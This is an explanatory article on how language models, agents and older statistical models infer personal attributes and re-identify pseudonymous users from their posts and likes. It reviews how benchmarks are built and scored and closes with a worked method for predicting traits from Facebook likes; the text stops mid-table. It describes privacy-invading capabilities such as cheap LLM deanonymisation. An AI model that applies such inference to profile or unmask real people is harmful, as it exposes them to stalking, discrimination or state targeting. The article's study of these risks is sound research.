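# How AI systems infer personal attributes from posts, purchases and text

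## Digital traces, personal attributes and profiles

Attribute inference means guessing facts about a person from records that do not state them. These records are called digital traces, and they include anything a person's activity leaves behind, such as a post, a like, a purchase, a photo or a chat message. The guessed facts are called attributes, and examples include age, home town, income, illness and personality. Advertisers have long inferred attributes from browsing and purchase histories. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now infer them from ordinary writing, with no special training for the task.

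Take an invented post on a discussion forum:

> Third night shift this week, then straight to the school run. At least the trams are back.

The writer states that they have worked three nights this week, that they take somebody to or from school, and that the trams are running again. A reader can infer that the writer probably looks after a school-age child, probably works somewhere like a hospital, a warehouse or a security firm, and almost certainly lives in a town with trams. The reader could also use the post's date to narrow down which town, since few will have restored a tram service that week. The post leaves open the writer's sex, income, health and politics, and whether the child is their own, since grandparents and nannies also do school runs.

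These guesses vary in quality, and *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models make up facts about their users, offers a useful way to sort them. The researchers gave a model three facts about a user and had it write a personalised answer. The same model then classified every claim it had made about the user as grounded in the three facts, a natural one-step inference from them, a stereotype about the user's group or occupation, or a fabrication. For the forum post, "works nights" is grounded, "looks after a child" is a one-step inference, "is a nurse, so probably a woman" is a stereotype, and "has two children" is a fabrication.

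Stereotypes are often right. If most night workers in a town are nurses, a system that always answers "nurse" for them will score well without learning anything about the individual writer. It only reproduces the base rate, the share of people in a group who have an attribute.

A profile is the set of attributes that a system assigns to one person, and it may be inaccurate or incomplete. In *Beyond Memorization*, the first broad test of how well language models infer personal attributes from text, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) represent a profile as a set of pairs. A model reads a text $t$ by a user $u$ and returns $\{(a_1, v_1), \dots, (a_k, v_k)\}$, where each $a$ is an attribute and each $v$ is the value guessed for it. A guess is right when $v$ equals $u^a$, the true value of that attribute for that user.

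A user model is a representation of a person that a system builds and uses to predict or influence what that person does. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe building one in two hops. The first extracts facts the user has given, roughly what chatbots store as "memories". The second derives conclusions the user never gave. In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager and mentions that she can still send a client handoff that night. The system records both facts, then infers with 78% confidence that she may feel work pressure while sick.

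Monteiro and colleagues use the word "inference" only for deriving attributes that the writer does not state. They point out that earlier privacy research, including work by Staab and colleagues, also counts attributes that the writer states outright. Two studies can therefore both report the accuracy of "attribute inference" but measure different mixtures of stated and unstated attributes.

### Kinds of attribute, and how to check a guess

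Demographic facts such as age, home town and occupation are the easiest to check because they have one right answer, most of them change slowly, and the person knows them. But researchers seldom have documents to check their guesses against. Staab and colleagues labelled eight attributes by reading the posts from 520 public Reddit profiles, so their ground truth (the answer against which a guess is checked) is itself a careful human guess. They produced 311 labels for sex, 251 for location and only 53 for income, presumably because people write about their salaries less than about where they live.

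Inferences about health, sexuality and politics can also be right or wrong, but people have reasons to hide these attributes and sometimes don't know them, as with an undiagnosed illness. Tests usually have to rely on people who have disclosed the attribute somewhere, and they may well write differently from people who keep it private and have more to lose from exposure. Accuracy measured on the first group may not carry over to the second.

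Psychological traits are harder still, because no register or medical test records a person's extraversion. The closest available ground truth is a score on a questionnaire, such as an inventory of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). People's answers vary a little from month to month, so even a perfect judge of character would not match the scores exactly.

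Intentions, such as a plan to move house or change jobs, can be checked only against later events. Those events can be quite clear, but many sincere intentions come to nothing. A company that acts on its guess also makes the guess harder to check. If it predicts that someone will buy a pram, shows them pram advertisements and then records a sale, it cannot easily tell whether it predicted the purchase or caused it.

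### Memorisation, inference and re-identification

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, which come to encode general knowledge, including which towns have trams and what sort of people work nights. A user can then give the model a new text and a question, and get an answer that draws on both the text and this knowledge. Older statistical models could not do this, so their builders had to train a separate model for each attribute, using data from many people whose attribute they already knew.

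An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. The model writes a search request, ordinary software runs it and returns the results as text, and the model then decides on the next step.

An AI system can produce a fact about someone in three ways, which discussions of AI and privacy often confuse. The model may have memorised the fact from its training data and be repeating it. It may have inferred the fact from a text it was given. Or someone may have used the model for re-identification, which means matching a pseudonymous account or record to a named person, or to another account of the same person. As Staab and colleagues point out, memorisation can expose only people who appear in the training data, while inference works on any text given to the model.

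It can be hard to tell memorisation from inference. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, re-examined cases in which models appear to leak email addresses and phone numbers. They gave open models with public training data the passage that came just before an email address in that data, and checked whether each model produced the address. The largest model did so about 1% of the time. They then measured how much of each address the prompt had already given away, as the length of the longest stretch of characters the two share, divided by the length of the address. This overlap averaged 0.90 when the model produced the address and 0.50 when it did not. There were almost no successes among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, and the pattern held across 32 languages. A model that sees a full name and a company's domain can produce firstname.lastname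 at that domain without having memorised the address.

That result comes from fairly small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and Staab and colleagues cite earlier work which found that memorisation grows with model size and with repetition in the data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) also cites a rise in memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75% after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller collection of text. Luo and colleagues therefore give good reason to distrust many reported leaks, but not to dismiss memorisation altogether.

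Recall can also be mistaken for inference. A model that reads an essay by a famous politician and names her home town may have recognised her. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tries to detect this shortcut by using synthetic texts that give public figures counterfactual biographies to probe where a model's answers come from. The concern is smaller for ordinary forum users. Staab and colleagues searched their Reddit data for memorised material and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

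Re-identification usually builds on inference but is a separate step. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as profiling an anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. The matching works because ordinary attributes become rare in combination. The paper cites computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Eighty years of birth dates and two gender categories make 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If each of 10,000 residents of a postal area were equally likely to have any of these combinations, about 84% would share theirs with nobody else in the area.

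Inferring a person's attributes and identifying that person can each happen without the other. An advertiser who wants to reach tired parents on night shifts doesn't need their names. In a classic attack, researchers matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public accounts on the film site IMDb, without first inferring anyone's age or home town. Lermen and colleagues take this attack as their starting point.

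Academic researchers have mostly studied other topics. Mireshghallah and Li collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and sorted them by the kind of incident each relates to.

| Kind of incident | Role of the model | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats its training data | Data store | 48.4% |
| A breach, a court case or a provider's policy exposes whole chats | None | 43.6% |
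| A model infers attributes from data that someone gives it | Inference engine | 5.8% |
| An agent passes on private material from chats or documents | Autonomous agent | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about one person | Search engine | 0.2% |

The 5.8% is about 77 papers in ten years, and the 0.2% is two or three. Mireshghallah and Li add that much of the 5.8% predates modern language models and deals with narrower problems, such as hiding attributes in the numerical codes that software uses to represent text. The count relies on sorting by a language model, which matched a human check on 96% of a sample of 50. It also leaves out older techniques such as logistic regression, and with them much of the work by psychologists and social scientists on predicting traits from likes and word use. Mainstream AI privacy research does neglect the subject, but the wider literature on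 attribute inference is much larger than 77 papers.

### Who draws the inferences

What a party can infer depends first on which traces it can obtain. Social media platforms see posts, likes, contacts, the time of every visit and often location. Advertisers reach people through those platforms and add their own sales records. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal records, buy data from shops, apps and public registers and combine it. They may know what a person buys and where their phone is at night without seeing anything the person has written.

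Chatbot conversations are a newer source of personal data. People tell chatbots about medical symptoms, money troubles and quarrels with relatives, in full sentences and with context. Mireshghallah and Li note that providers can also collect uploaded files, voice recordings, feedback and the length of a session. They also report that in September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended the time it keeps consumer chats from 30 days to five years unless the user opts out, and that Google's default for its Gemini assistant was 18 months.

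Providers and advertisers are also no longer separate, since OpenAI has introduced advertisements that draw on the content of ChatGPT conversations. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own histories, and the participants were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using those inferences than with the provider doing so. The sample is small, so this is only weak evidence of users' attitudes in general.

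States have tax, police and border records and can compel companies to hand over other records. Lermen and colleagues worry in particular about governments linking pseudonymous accounts to dissidents and journalists. Employers can read what applicants post in public, and they also hold their own staff's emails and chat logs, often going back years.

Stalkers and scammers generally have the least data. They work from public posts, although a former partner also starts with the victim's birth date, a list of friends and a fair idea of how the victim writes. For most of the web's history, the labour of going through all this material limited what such people could do.

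### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection that scattered public facts have because collecting them takes effort. The term entered American law in 1989 with a Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A television correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's criminal record, arguing that arrests and convictions are public events and that courthouses already keep the records. The Court ruled against them. Justice Stevens wrote in the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that there is "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information." In *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision*, the U.S. Department of Justice (1989) advised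 federal agencies that, under the ruling, a fact can be publicly available somewhere and still deserve protection.

The Court had physical barriers in mind. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on *practical obscurity* lists travel, the passage of time and the limits of indexing, and notes that the internet lowers all of them. *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) adapts the idea to the web. It defines online information as obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, access without a password or similar barrier, a link to an identified person, and clarity, meaning that an outsider can understand it. The forum post about trams is open to anyone and a search engine can find it, but it is obscure because the writer uses a pseudonym and most strangers would not see the significance of the trams.

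Search engines had already reduced the first kind of obscurity when Hartzog and Stutzman wrote. Language models affect the last two, because they can interpret an oblique remark and help identify its author. Lermen and colleagues say that their system uses the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that what has changed is the cost. They paid between $1 and $4 per profile to find a name. Staab and colleagues took roughly 112 hours to label 520 profiles with personal attributes by hand, about 13 minutes each, and estimate that a model does this 240 times faster.

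They conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for pseudonymous users, which is probably too sweeping a claim to make about all of them. Their main test of that further step used accounts whose owners had openly linked them to LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before searching. They acknowledge that such people are easier to find than most. But practical obscurity has always depended on how much it costs to find someone, and a few dollars will not deter somebody looking for a particular person.

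## How tests of attribute inference are built and scored

How well obscurity still protects people depends partly on how often systems guess their attributes correctly. To measure this, researchers collect traces from people whose attributes they know, or think they know, then have a system guess those attributes and mark its guesses. The score depends on the system's skill, but also on how the researchers got their labels, whom they included in the test and how strictly they marked, so a score of 85% can mean quite different things in two studies.

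### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to label people's attributes is to ask them. For a contest described in *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015* (Rangel, Celli and colleagues, 2015), Twitter users reported their age and gender, took a short personality test and gave permission for the use of their tweets. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) similarly used 10,000 posts by 1,000 survey respondents who had reported nine attributes. Some respondents will have lied or ticked the wrong box, but most such errors have little to do with how a person writes, so they tend to lower a system's score.

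Labels can also come from records. Daelemans, Kestemont and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of PAN 2019*, matched verified Twitter accounts to entries in Wikidata, a public database, which gave them each celebrity's gender, birth year and occupation. They estimated the matching's error rate at 0.6%. They also labelled each celebrity's degree of fame from their number of Twitter followers. Public records of this quality exist mainly for famous people. Platforms hold sign-up details for everyone else, but outside researchers can rarely use them.

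When researchers can't ask people about their attributes or look them up in records, human annotators guess them from the traces people leave, as Staab and colleagues did with Reddit profiles. A system's score then measures its agreement with the annotators. An error based on a stereotype they share counts as correct, and a correct inference they missed gets no credit.

For *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) invented the commenters, so they knew the right answers and could check how often human readers were wrong. Their human labels matched those answers in 83% of cases. The annotators of the earlier Reddit data had agreed with one another about 90% of the time. The two figures come from different texts, but they suggest that agreement between readers overestimates how often readers are right.

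Language models now do some of this labelling. In *Who Can See Through You?* (2025), a study of what photos reveal about people, a GPT model labelled the attributes a viewer could infer from each image. On a sample of 100 images, 89% of its labels agreed with human annotators, and it found 86% of the attributes they had marked. This check, too, compares the labels with other observers' judgments, not with facts about the person in the photo.

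Labels are circular when a system has inferred them from the same kind of trace that the test uses. Pagan and colleagues found that news and social concerns made up 15.3% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over. Suppose a researcher labels people as old because they post about news, then tests whether a second system can guess their age. The second system will score well if it has learned the same association, even on young people who post about news and were mislabeled as old.

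PANDORA, a large collection of Reddit comments, includes self-declared gender for about 3,200 of its 10,295 users and gender predicted from text for all of them. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), a study of online discussion, used the predictions and so referred to "female- and male-attributed users". The errors in such predictions aren't random. *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) tested a gender classifier on users who had declared their gender. The classifier was wrong about 14.4% of the women and 8.1% of the men, and it mistook women for men more often if their reported personality type was "thinking" rather than "feeling".

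### Whom and what the test includes

Researchers naturally look for profiles that reveal something, since an empty account makes a dull test. But this raises the score. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, splits accuracy into parts that make the effect visible:

$$\text{Acc} = L \cdot RA + G$$

Here $L$ is the share of questions whose answers are in the traces or can be inferred from them, $RA$ is the share of those questions that the system gets right, and $G$ is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck, with no support in the traces.

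Suppose a set of posts reveals 40% of the attributes being tested. A system infers 90% of those correctly and guesses the rest, getting one in three right. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 56%. If the researchers first remove every attribute that the posts don't reveal, the same system scores 90%. Staab and colleagues could label income for only about a tenth of their profiles, so their accuracy on income applies to people whose posts hint at money and is little evidence of accuracy for everyone else.

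Guessing can account for most correct answers when researchers leave the unsupported questions in. Al Ameen put 128 questions about each of sixteen invented firms to six systems, four of them language models. For 56 of the questions, no system gave a correct answer about any firm. Al Ameen's own program got 512 of 1,842 answers right, but 465 of those were just the most common answer, usually "no" to a question such as whether the firm was about to be bought. Guessing accounted for an even larger share in the test on sixteen invented people. These are small synthetic tests by a single researcher, and $G$ may differ in other tests, but the formula applies to any test.

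### Marking the answers

The basic measure is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of people tested. Top-$k$ accuracy gives the system $k$ attempts per person:

$$\text{Acc@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \in \{\hat{y}_{i,1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{i,k}\}\,\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $y_i$ is the label of person $i$, the $\hat{y}$ are the system's guesses in order, and the bracket counts as 1 if the label is among them. In the example in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a system that answers "Kuwait", "Qatar", "Bahrain" for somebody in Qatar fails on top-1 accuracy and succeeds on top-3. The second figure is useful if an investigator can check a shortlist. It is worthless for an attribute with three possible values, because three guesses are then always enough.

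Free-text answers need a rule for what counts as a match. Another language model often applies the rule. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), the model sorts guesses into correct, incorrect and less precise than the truth. The rules vary widely. In *GraphProfiler* (2026), Khan, He and colleagues accept an age range that contains the true age and a location that is correct but less specific than the label. Daelemans and colleagues accepted a birth year within two to nine years of the true one, with a wider margin for older people.

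Merging categories also makes a test easier. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) merged three of the five social classes in its survey data (lower middle, middle and upper middle) into one. It also merged moderate politics with the "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative" answers. A system that always answers "middle class, moderate" will do well on such a test in most countries.

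Listing the possible answers in a test helps the model and can hide its failures. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared two ways of asking six language models about the ages of the people who wrote three handwritten exam answers. Failures looked much milder when the models only had to match answers to ages than when they faced open questions. Three exam answers on one topic are too few to show how common these failures are.

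Any accuracy figure needs a comparison with always guessing the commonest answer. If $n_c$ people in the test have value $c$, that strategy scores

$$b = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

and the ratio $(\text{Acc} - b)/(1 - b)$ gives the share of the remaining errors that the system removes. With two equally common values, 84% accuracy removes 68% of the errors. If one value covers 80% of people, the same 84% removes only a fifth.

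Some studies compare a model's accuracy with random guessing, which is easier to beat than always giving the most common answer. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model guessed people's preferred party from the advertisements they had seen and was right 35.13% of the time, against 20% for a random choice. If 40% of the people in such a test supported one party, always naming that party would beat the model.

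### Rare attributes and false alarms

Accuracy is a poor measure for attributes that few people have. The alternatives start from the cases that the system flags. If $TP$ is the number of people it flags correctly, $FP$ the number it flags wrongly and $FN$ the number it misses, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Many studies combine precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) in the F1 score, $2PR/(P + R)$. Recall is also called sensitivity. Its counterpart, specificity, is the share of people without the attribute whom the system correctly identifies as not having it.

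Suppose 2% of 100,000 people have an illness, and a system infers it from their posts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Have the illness | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,800 | 11,600 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 88,200 | 88,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system finds 1,800 of the 2,000 people who are ill. But it also flags 9,800 healthy people, because a tenth of a very large group is still a large group. Only 1,800 of the 11,600 people it flags have the illness, or about 16%. In general, with base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

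$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi)(1 - c)}$$

The system's accuracy is 90%, lower than the 98% it would get by labeling everybody healthy. On a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the same system's precision would be 90%. Researchers often balance their test sets this way for good statistical reasons, but the resulting precision figures don't carry over to the general population.

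Whether 16% is good enough depends on the use. People in the flagged group are nearly eight times as likely to be ill as people picked at random, which would be very useful to an advertiser of medicines. But an employer who rejected everyone in the group would be wrong about five people in six.

Most systems give each person a score, and the user chooses how high it must be before the system flags anyone. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Recall at fixed precision describes this trade-off by setting the acceptable level of error first:

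$$R@p = \max_{t\,:\,P(t) \ge p} R(t)$$

Recall at precision $p$ is the largest share of true cases that the system can find at any threshold $t$ that keeps precision at $p$ or above. It suits tasks where a wrong claim does serious harm, such as putting a name to an anonymous account. In the example, a system that found 1,800 cases at 90% precision could wrongly flag at most 200 of the 98,000 healthy people, which would require a specificity of about 99.8%.

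AUC, which is short for "area under the curve", summarises all thresholds in one number. If $s^+$ is the score of a random person with the attribute and $s^-$ that of a random person without it,

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC compares one person from each group, so it does not depend on the base rate. This makes it convenient for comparing systems, but a system with a high AUC can still have very low precision. If the system in the table gives only yes or no answers, its AUC is exactly 0.90.

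### Ages and personality scores

For attributes on a scale, researchers usually report a typical error or a correlation. The mean absolute error is the average distance between guess and truth. The root mean square error, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$, penalises large misses more heavily. Both need a baseline for comparison. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of the 300 invented people in SynthPAI, a dataset by Yukhymenko and colleagues, from the internal state of a language model that had processed their comments. The average error was 6.56 years, and 47.7% of the estimates fell within five years of the truth. Guessing the median age for everyone gave an average error of 11.30 years, with 24.0% of guesses within five years.

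Correlation measures whether high guesses go with high true values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation between people that a straight-line prediction accounts for. Moderate correlations sound more impressive than they are for judging an individual. The best such prediction shrinks the root mean square error by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ compared with giving everybody the average. At $r$ = 0.39 that is a reduction of 8%, and at $r$ = 0.75 it is 34%.

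### Tests on real people

The longest series of public tests comes from PAN, a set of annual contests in text analysis. Teams submit software, and the organisers run it on texts by authors whose labels the teams have not seen. *Overview of the author profiling task at PAN 2013*, by Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, describes the first profiling contest, in which 21 participants guessed age and gender from anonymous texts. By 2019 there were 55 teams.

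The 2015 contest added personality and used tweets in four languages. In English, the best results were 85.9% for gender and 83.8% for age in four bands. Always choosing the most common age band would have scored 41%. The best team got both gender and age right for 72.5% of authors. In Dutch, the best gender score was 96.9%, but the test had only 32 authors, so that is 31 correct answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to almost 100%, and choosing the best of some twenty teams makes a lucky score more likely. One team predicted the agreeableness scores of all 32 Dutch authors with no error. Since people's own scores vary from one test to the next, this probably has more to do with the tiny test set than with the tweets. Rangel and colleagues attribute the low Dutch errors to the small number of authors.

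The 2019 test was much larger. It used 100 tweets from each account and equal numbers of men and women. The best gender scores in English among the 55 teams were about 84%, compared with 80% for a simple program that counted words. The celebrity task was harder because it had more possible answers. The winning system's F1 scores on the main test set were 0.73 for gender, 0.62 for birth year and 0.52 for occupation.

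These results come from older statistical methods, and current language models could probably do at least as well with the same tweets. PAN now covers other problems, such as detecting AI-written text, and none of the five tasks in the 2026 programme on CLEF's *PAN* page involves inferring an author's attributes.

PANDORA has far more text per person. Gjurković and colleagues collected 17.6 million comments by about 10,300 Reddit users and took labels from users' descriptions of themselves, mostly in "flairs", the short self-descriptions that appear beside a username. They found the gender of 3,084 users, the age of 2,324 and the Myers-Briggs type of 9,084, though most personality psychologists reject the Myers-Briggs test, which is popular online. Big Five scores were harder to get. The researchers searched for comments in which people reported results from online tests, converted the different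 scales to percentiles and got scores for 1,608 users. They excluded results from services that predict personality from text, because these would have made the labels circular.

People who post their personality scores are unusual. PANDORA's average user is at the 62nd percentile for openness and the 37th for extraversion. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) adds that the collection method missed everyone who had posted a screenshot instead of typing out their scores. The skew also affects scoring, because a model that always answers "intuitive" rather than "sensing" is right for about 89% of the users with a Myers-Briggs label. Gjurković and colleagues therefore report macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each type. Always answering "intuitive" scores 0.47 on that measure, and their best model scored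 0.61.

Their best models predicted demographics much better than personality, with a macro-F1 of 0.90 for gender and a correlation of 0.75 for age. Correlations for the Big Five ranged from 0.27 for openness to 0.39 for extraversion. More recently, Khan and colleagues ran three methods based on the language model GPT-4o on 208 PANDORA users, after removing posts that directly revealed age or sex. Overall accuracy on age and sex was 92.1%, 84.6% and 57.0%. The method with the lowest accuracy did not finish for 64 users with long histories, each of whom counted as a failure. It scored 82.2% on the users for whom all three methods finished.

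### Tests on invented people

SynthPAI uses invented people instead of real ones. Yukhymenko and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 profiles, each with eight attributes and a writing style. Language models then played these characters in 103 simulated Reddit threads, producing 7,823 comments. They were instructed to reflect their profiles without stating the attributes. GPT-4 marked which comments allowed an attribute to be inferred, a person checked and corrected the marks, and the researchers rated the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5. Accuracy falls as rated difficulty rises, both on SynthPAI and on SPIA, a benchmark for anonymisation tools that appears in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026).

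Finally, the researchers kept only the labels that followed from the comments and matched the invented profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400. GPT-4, the best of 18 models, got 76% of these right, or about 840 attributes. That is 35% of the 2,400 in the profiles. It would also have guessed some of the other 1,290 correctly by luck, but the test doesn't count those. In Al Ameen's formula, this selection pushes $L$ close to 1.

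Khan and colleagues have since reported higher scores, 86.7% to 88.7%, for their three GPT-4o methods. But they used a smaller selection of 700 labels, the same number as in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), and their lenient matching rule, so the difference between 76% and 88.7% doesn't measure progress between two models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

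Yukhymenko and colleagues tested in two ways whether results on invented people carry over to real ones. They asked 40 people to tell real comments from synthetic ones, and the participants were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. They also repeated the main experiments of Staab and colleagues on synthetic text and found that the models ranked in roughly the same order, with accuracy about 10% lower. GPT-4 scored 12.3 points lower than on real data for relationship status, but 5.2 points higher for education. The researchers think the synthetic test is harder mainly because real people sometimes just state their age or home town.

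This is decent evidence for ranking models, but weaker evidence for the absolute scores. A language model that plays a 45-year-old nurse writes what it associates with 45-year-old nurses, and another language model may find those associations easier to read than the habits of an actual nurse. Human judges who look at one comment at a time would not notice this difference. The invented population's base rates also come from GPT-4 rather than a census. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* notes that SynthPAI's simulated users have shorter histories and shorter posts than real Reddit users.

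Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, built a newer benchmark for accounts that combine text and pictures. They first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote to learn how people reveal personal attributes, and kept that material private. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to create 50 fictional users with 28 attributes each, plan which attributes to reveal, and spread the clues across ten posts per user. An image model produced 1,569 pictures, and seven annotators checked them and had errors corrected. The plan calls for revealing 781 of 1,393 attributes, and 63% of those require clues from more than one post.

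Peng and colleagues score systems by how precise and how sensitive their findings are. Their Privacy Exposure Score is

$$\text{PES} = \frac{\sum_j g_j s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

where $g_j$, from 0 to 1, is how specific the correct guess for attribute $j$ is, and $s_j$, from 1 to 5, is how sensitive that attribute is for that user. Suppose a system finds the name of someone's dog ($g$ = 1, $s$ = 1) but only the city of their home address ($g$ = 0.4, $s$ = 4). It has got something right about both attributes, so its plain accuracy is 100%. Its exposure score is (1 + 1.6)/5 = 0.52.

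The best system, an agent that Peng and colleagues designed, got at least a coarse answer right for 71% of the revealed attributes and had an exposure score of 0.55. A simpler agent with the same tools scored 63% and 0.44, and a model that read only the text scored 34% and 0.22. When the researchers removed the step in which their agent checks its evidence, it made more vague guesses that happened to be right, so its accuracy rose to 74% but its exposure score fell to 0.50. The version without this step therefore looks more dangerous when judged by accuracy, but less dangerous when judged by exposure score.

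The exposure score covers only the attributes that the posts were meant to reveal, so it doesn't penalize a system for inventing other claims about the user. It is in effect a weighted form of recall, and readers would also need a precision figure to judge how far to trust a profile.

### Releasing the data, and contamination

Labelling a real person's posts with personal attributes creates a profile of that person, and researchers have handled this privacy problem in different ways. The organisers of PAN 2015 anonymised the tweets and gave only the task's participants password-protected access. Gjurković and colleagues did not ask PANDORA's users for consent. They relied on a research ethics rule that permits archival studies if disclosure would not put participants at risk. A university ethics board approved their work, and they remove users' content on request. Somebody who mentioned their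 age in a forum may not have expected to end up in a personality dataset. Staab and colleagues did not release their labelled Reddit profiles, which protects the users but prevents anyone else from checking the labels.

Synthetic data largely resolve this conflict. Yukhymenko and colleagues published SynthPAI and the program that generates it, while acknowledging that their work could help someone train better attack models. Peng and colleagues plan to release their invented users and scoring software to everyone, but will share parts of their agent only with researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

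However, public test data can end up in the training data of the systems being tested. This contamination lets a model recall answers that it should have to infer. Gjurković and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that training data often includes Reddit comments. Removing a PANDORA user's statement of age from the test does not help if the model was trained on that statement and recognises the user's other comments. SynthPAI and its labels have been public since June 2024. The original GPT-4o came out a month earlier, so it can't have learned from the published version, but later models could have. A simple check would be to generate new characters with the published program and see whether a model does worse on them than on the old ones.

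## Trained models that predict traits from likes and word use

Older statistical models avoid this kind of contamination because they learn only from the labelled data about people that a researcher supplies. They don't need written text, so they work on likes and page visits as well as posts.

### From a table of likes to a guess

The first step is to build a table with a row for each person and a column for each page they might have liked. The entry is 1 if the person liked the page and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, the last column holds the attribute the model should learn to predict.

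| | New band | Video game | Film | Gardening magazine | Classic cars | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 42 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 46 |

Predicting age directly from the pages, with one weight per page, works badly on real data, where there are tens of thousands of pages instead of five and most people like only a few of them. With so many weights to set, the model would mostly learn chance patterns in the sample.

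The second step therefore squeezes the pages into a much smaller number of components. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which splits the table of likes $M$ into three parts:

$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each column of $V$ is a set of weights on the pages, and the matching number in $\Sigma$ measures how much of the pattern in the table that set accounts for. The researcher keeps only the $k$ most important sets, $V_k$, and gives each person $k$ scores in place of all their likes:

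$$C = M V_k$$

In the example, two components account for 92% of the table (measured by squared entries). The first puts similar positive weights on all five pages, so it mostly measures how many pages a person likes. The second gives the band and the video game a weight of 0.5, the film 0, and the gardening magazine and the classic cars −0.5. Ana and Ben score 1 on this component, and Cleo and Dev score −1. The film's weight is 0 because one person in each pair likes it. The calculation has not used anyone's age so far and separates the two pairs only by which pages people like together.

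The third step is a regression, which finds the weights that best turn the scores into the known answers:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \dots + \beta_k C_k$$

Here the best fit is age = 35 + 0 × $C_1$ − 9 × $C_2$. It puts Ana and Ben at 26 and Cleo and Dev at 44, which is two years out for each of them. A newcomer who likes only the band scores 0.5 on the second component, so the model guesses 30.5. For a yes-or-no attribute, logistic regression turns the same weighted sum into a probability:

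$$\Pr(y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \dots + \beta_k C_k)}}$$

The same steps work on text if each column stands for a word and each entry counts how often a person uses it. In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) derived the traits themselves from patterns of word use, whereas most researchers start from traits psychologists have already defined.

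### What Facebook likes predicted

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel applied the method to 58,466 American volunteers and 55,814 things they had liked on Facebook. The volunteers had used myPersonality, an app for taking psychological tests and donating Facebook data to research. The table held about 10 million likes, so only 0.3% of its cells contained a 1. The researchers kept 100 components, or 30 for a few attributes with little data. They fitted each model on nine tenths of the people, predicted the attribute for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

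| Attribute | Source of the label | Score |
|---|---|---|
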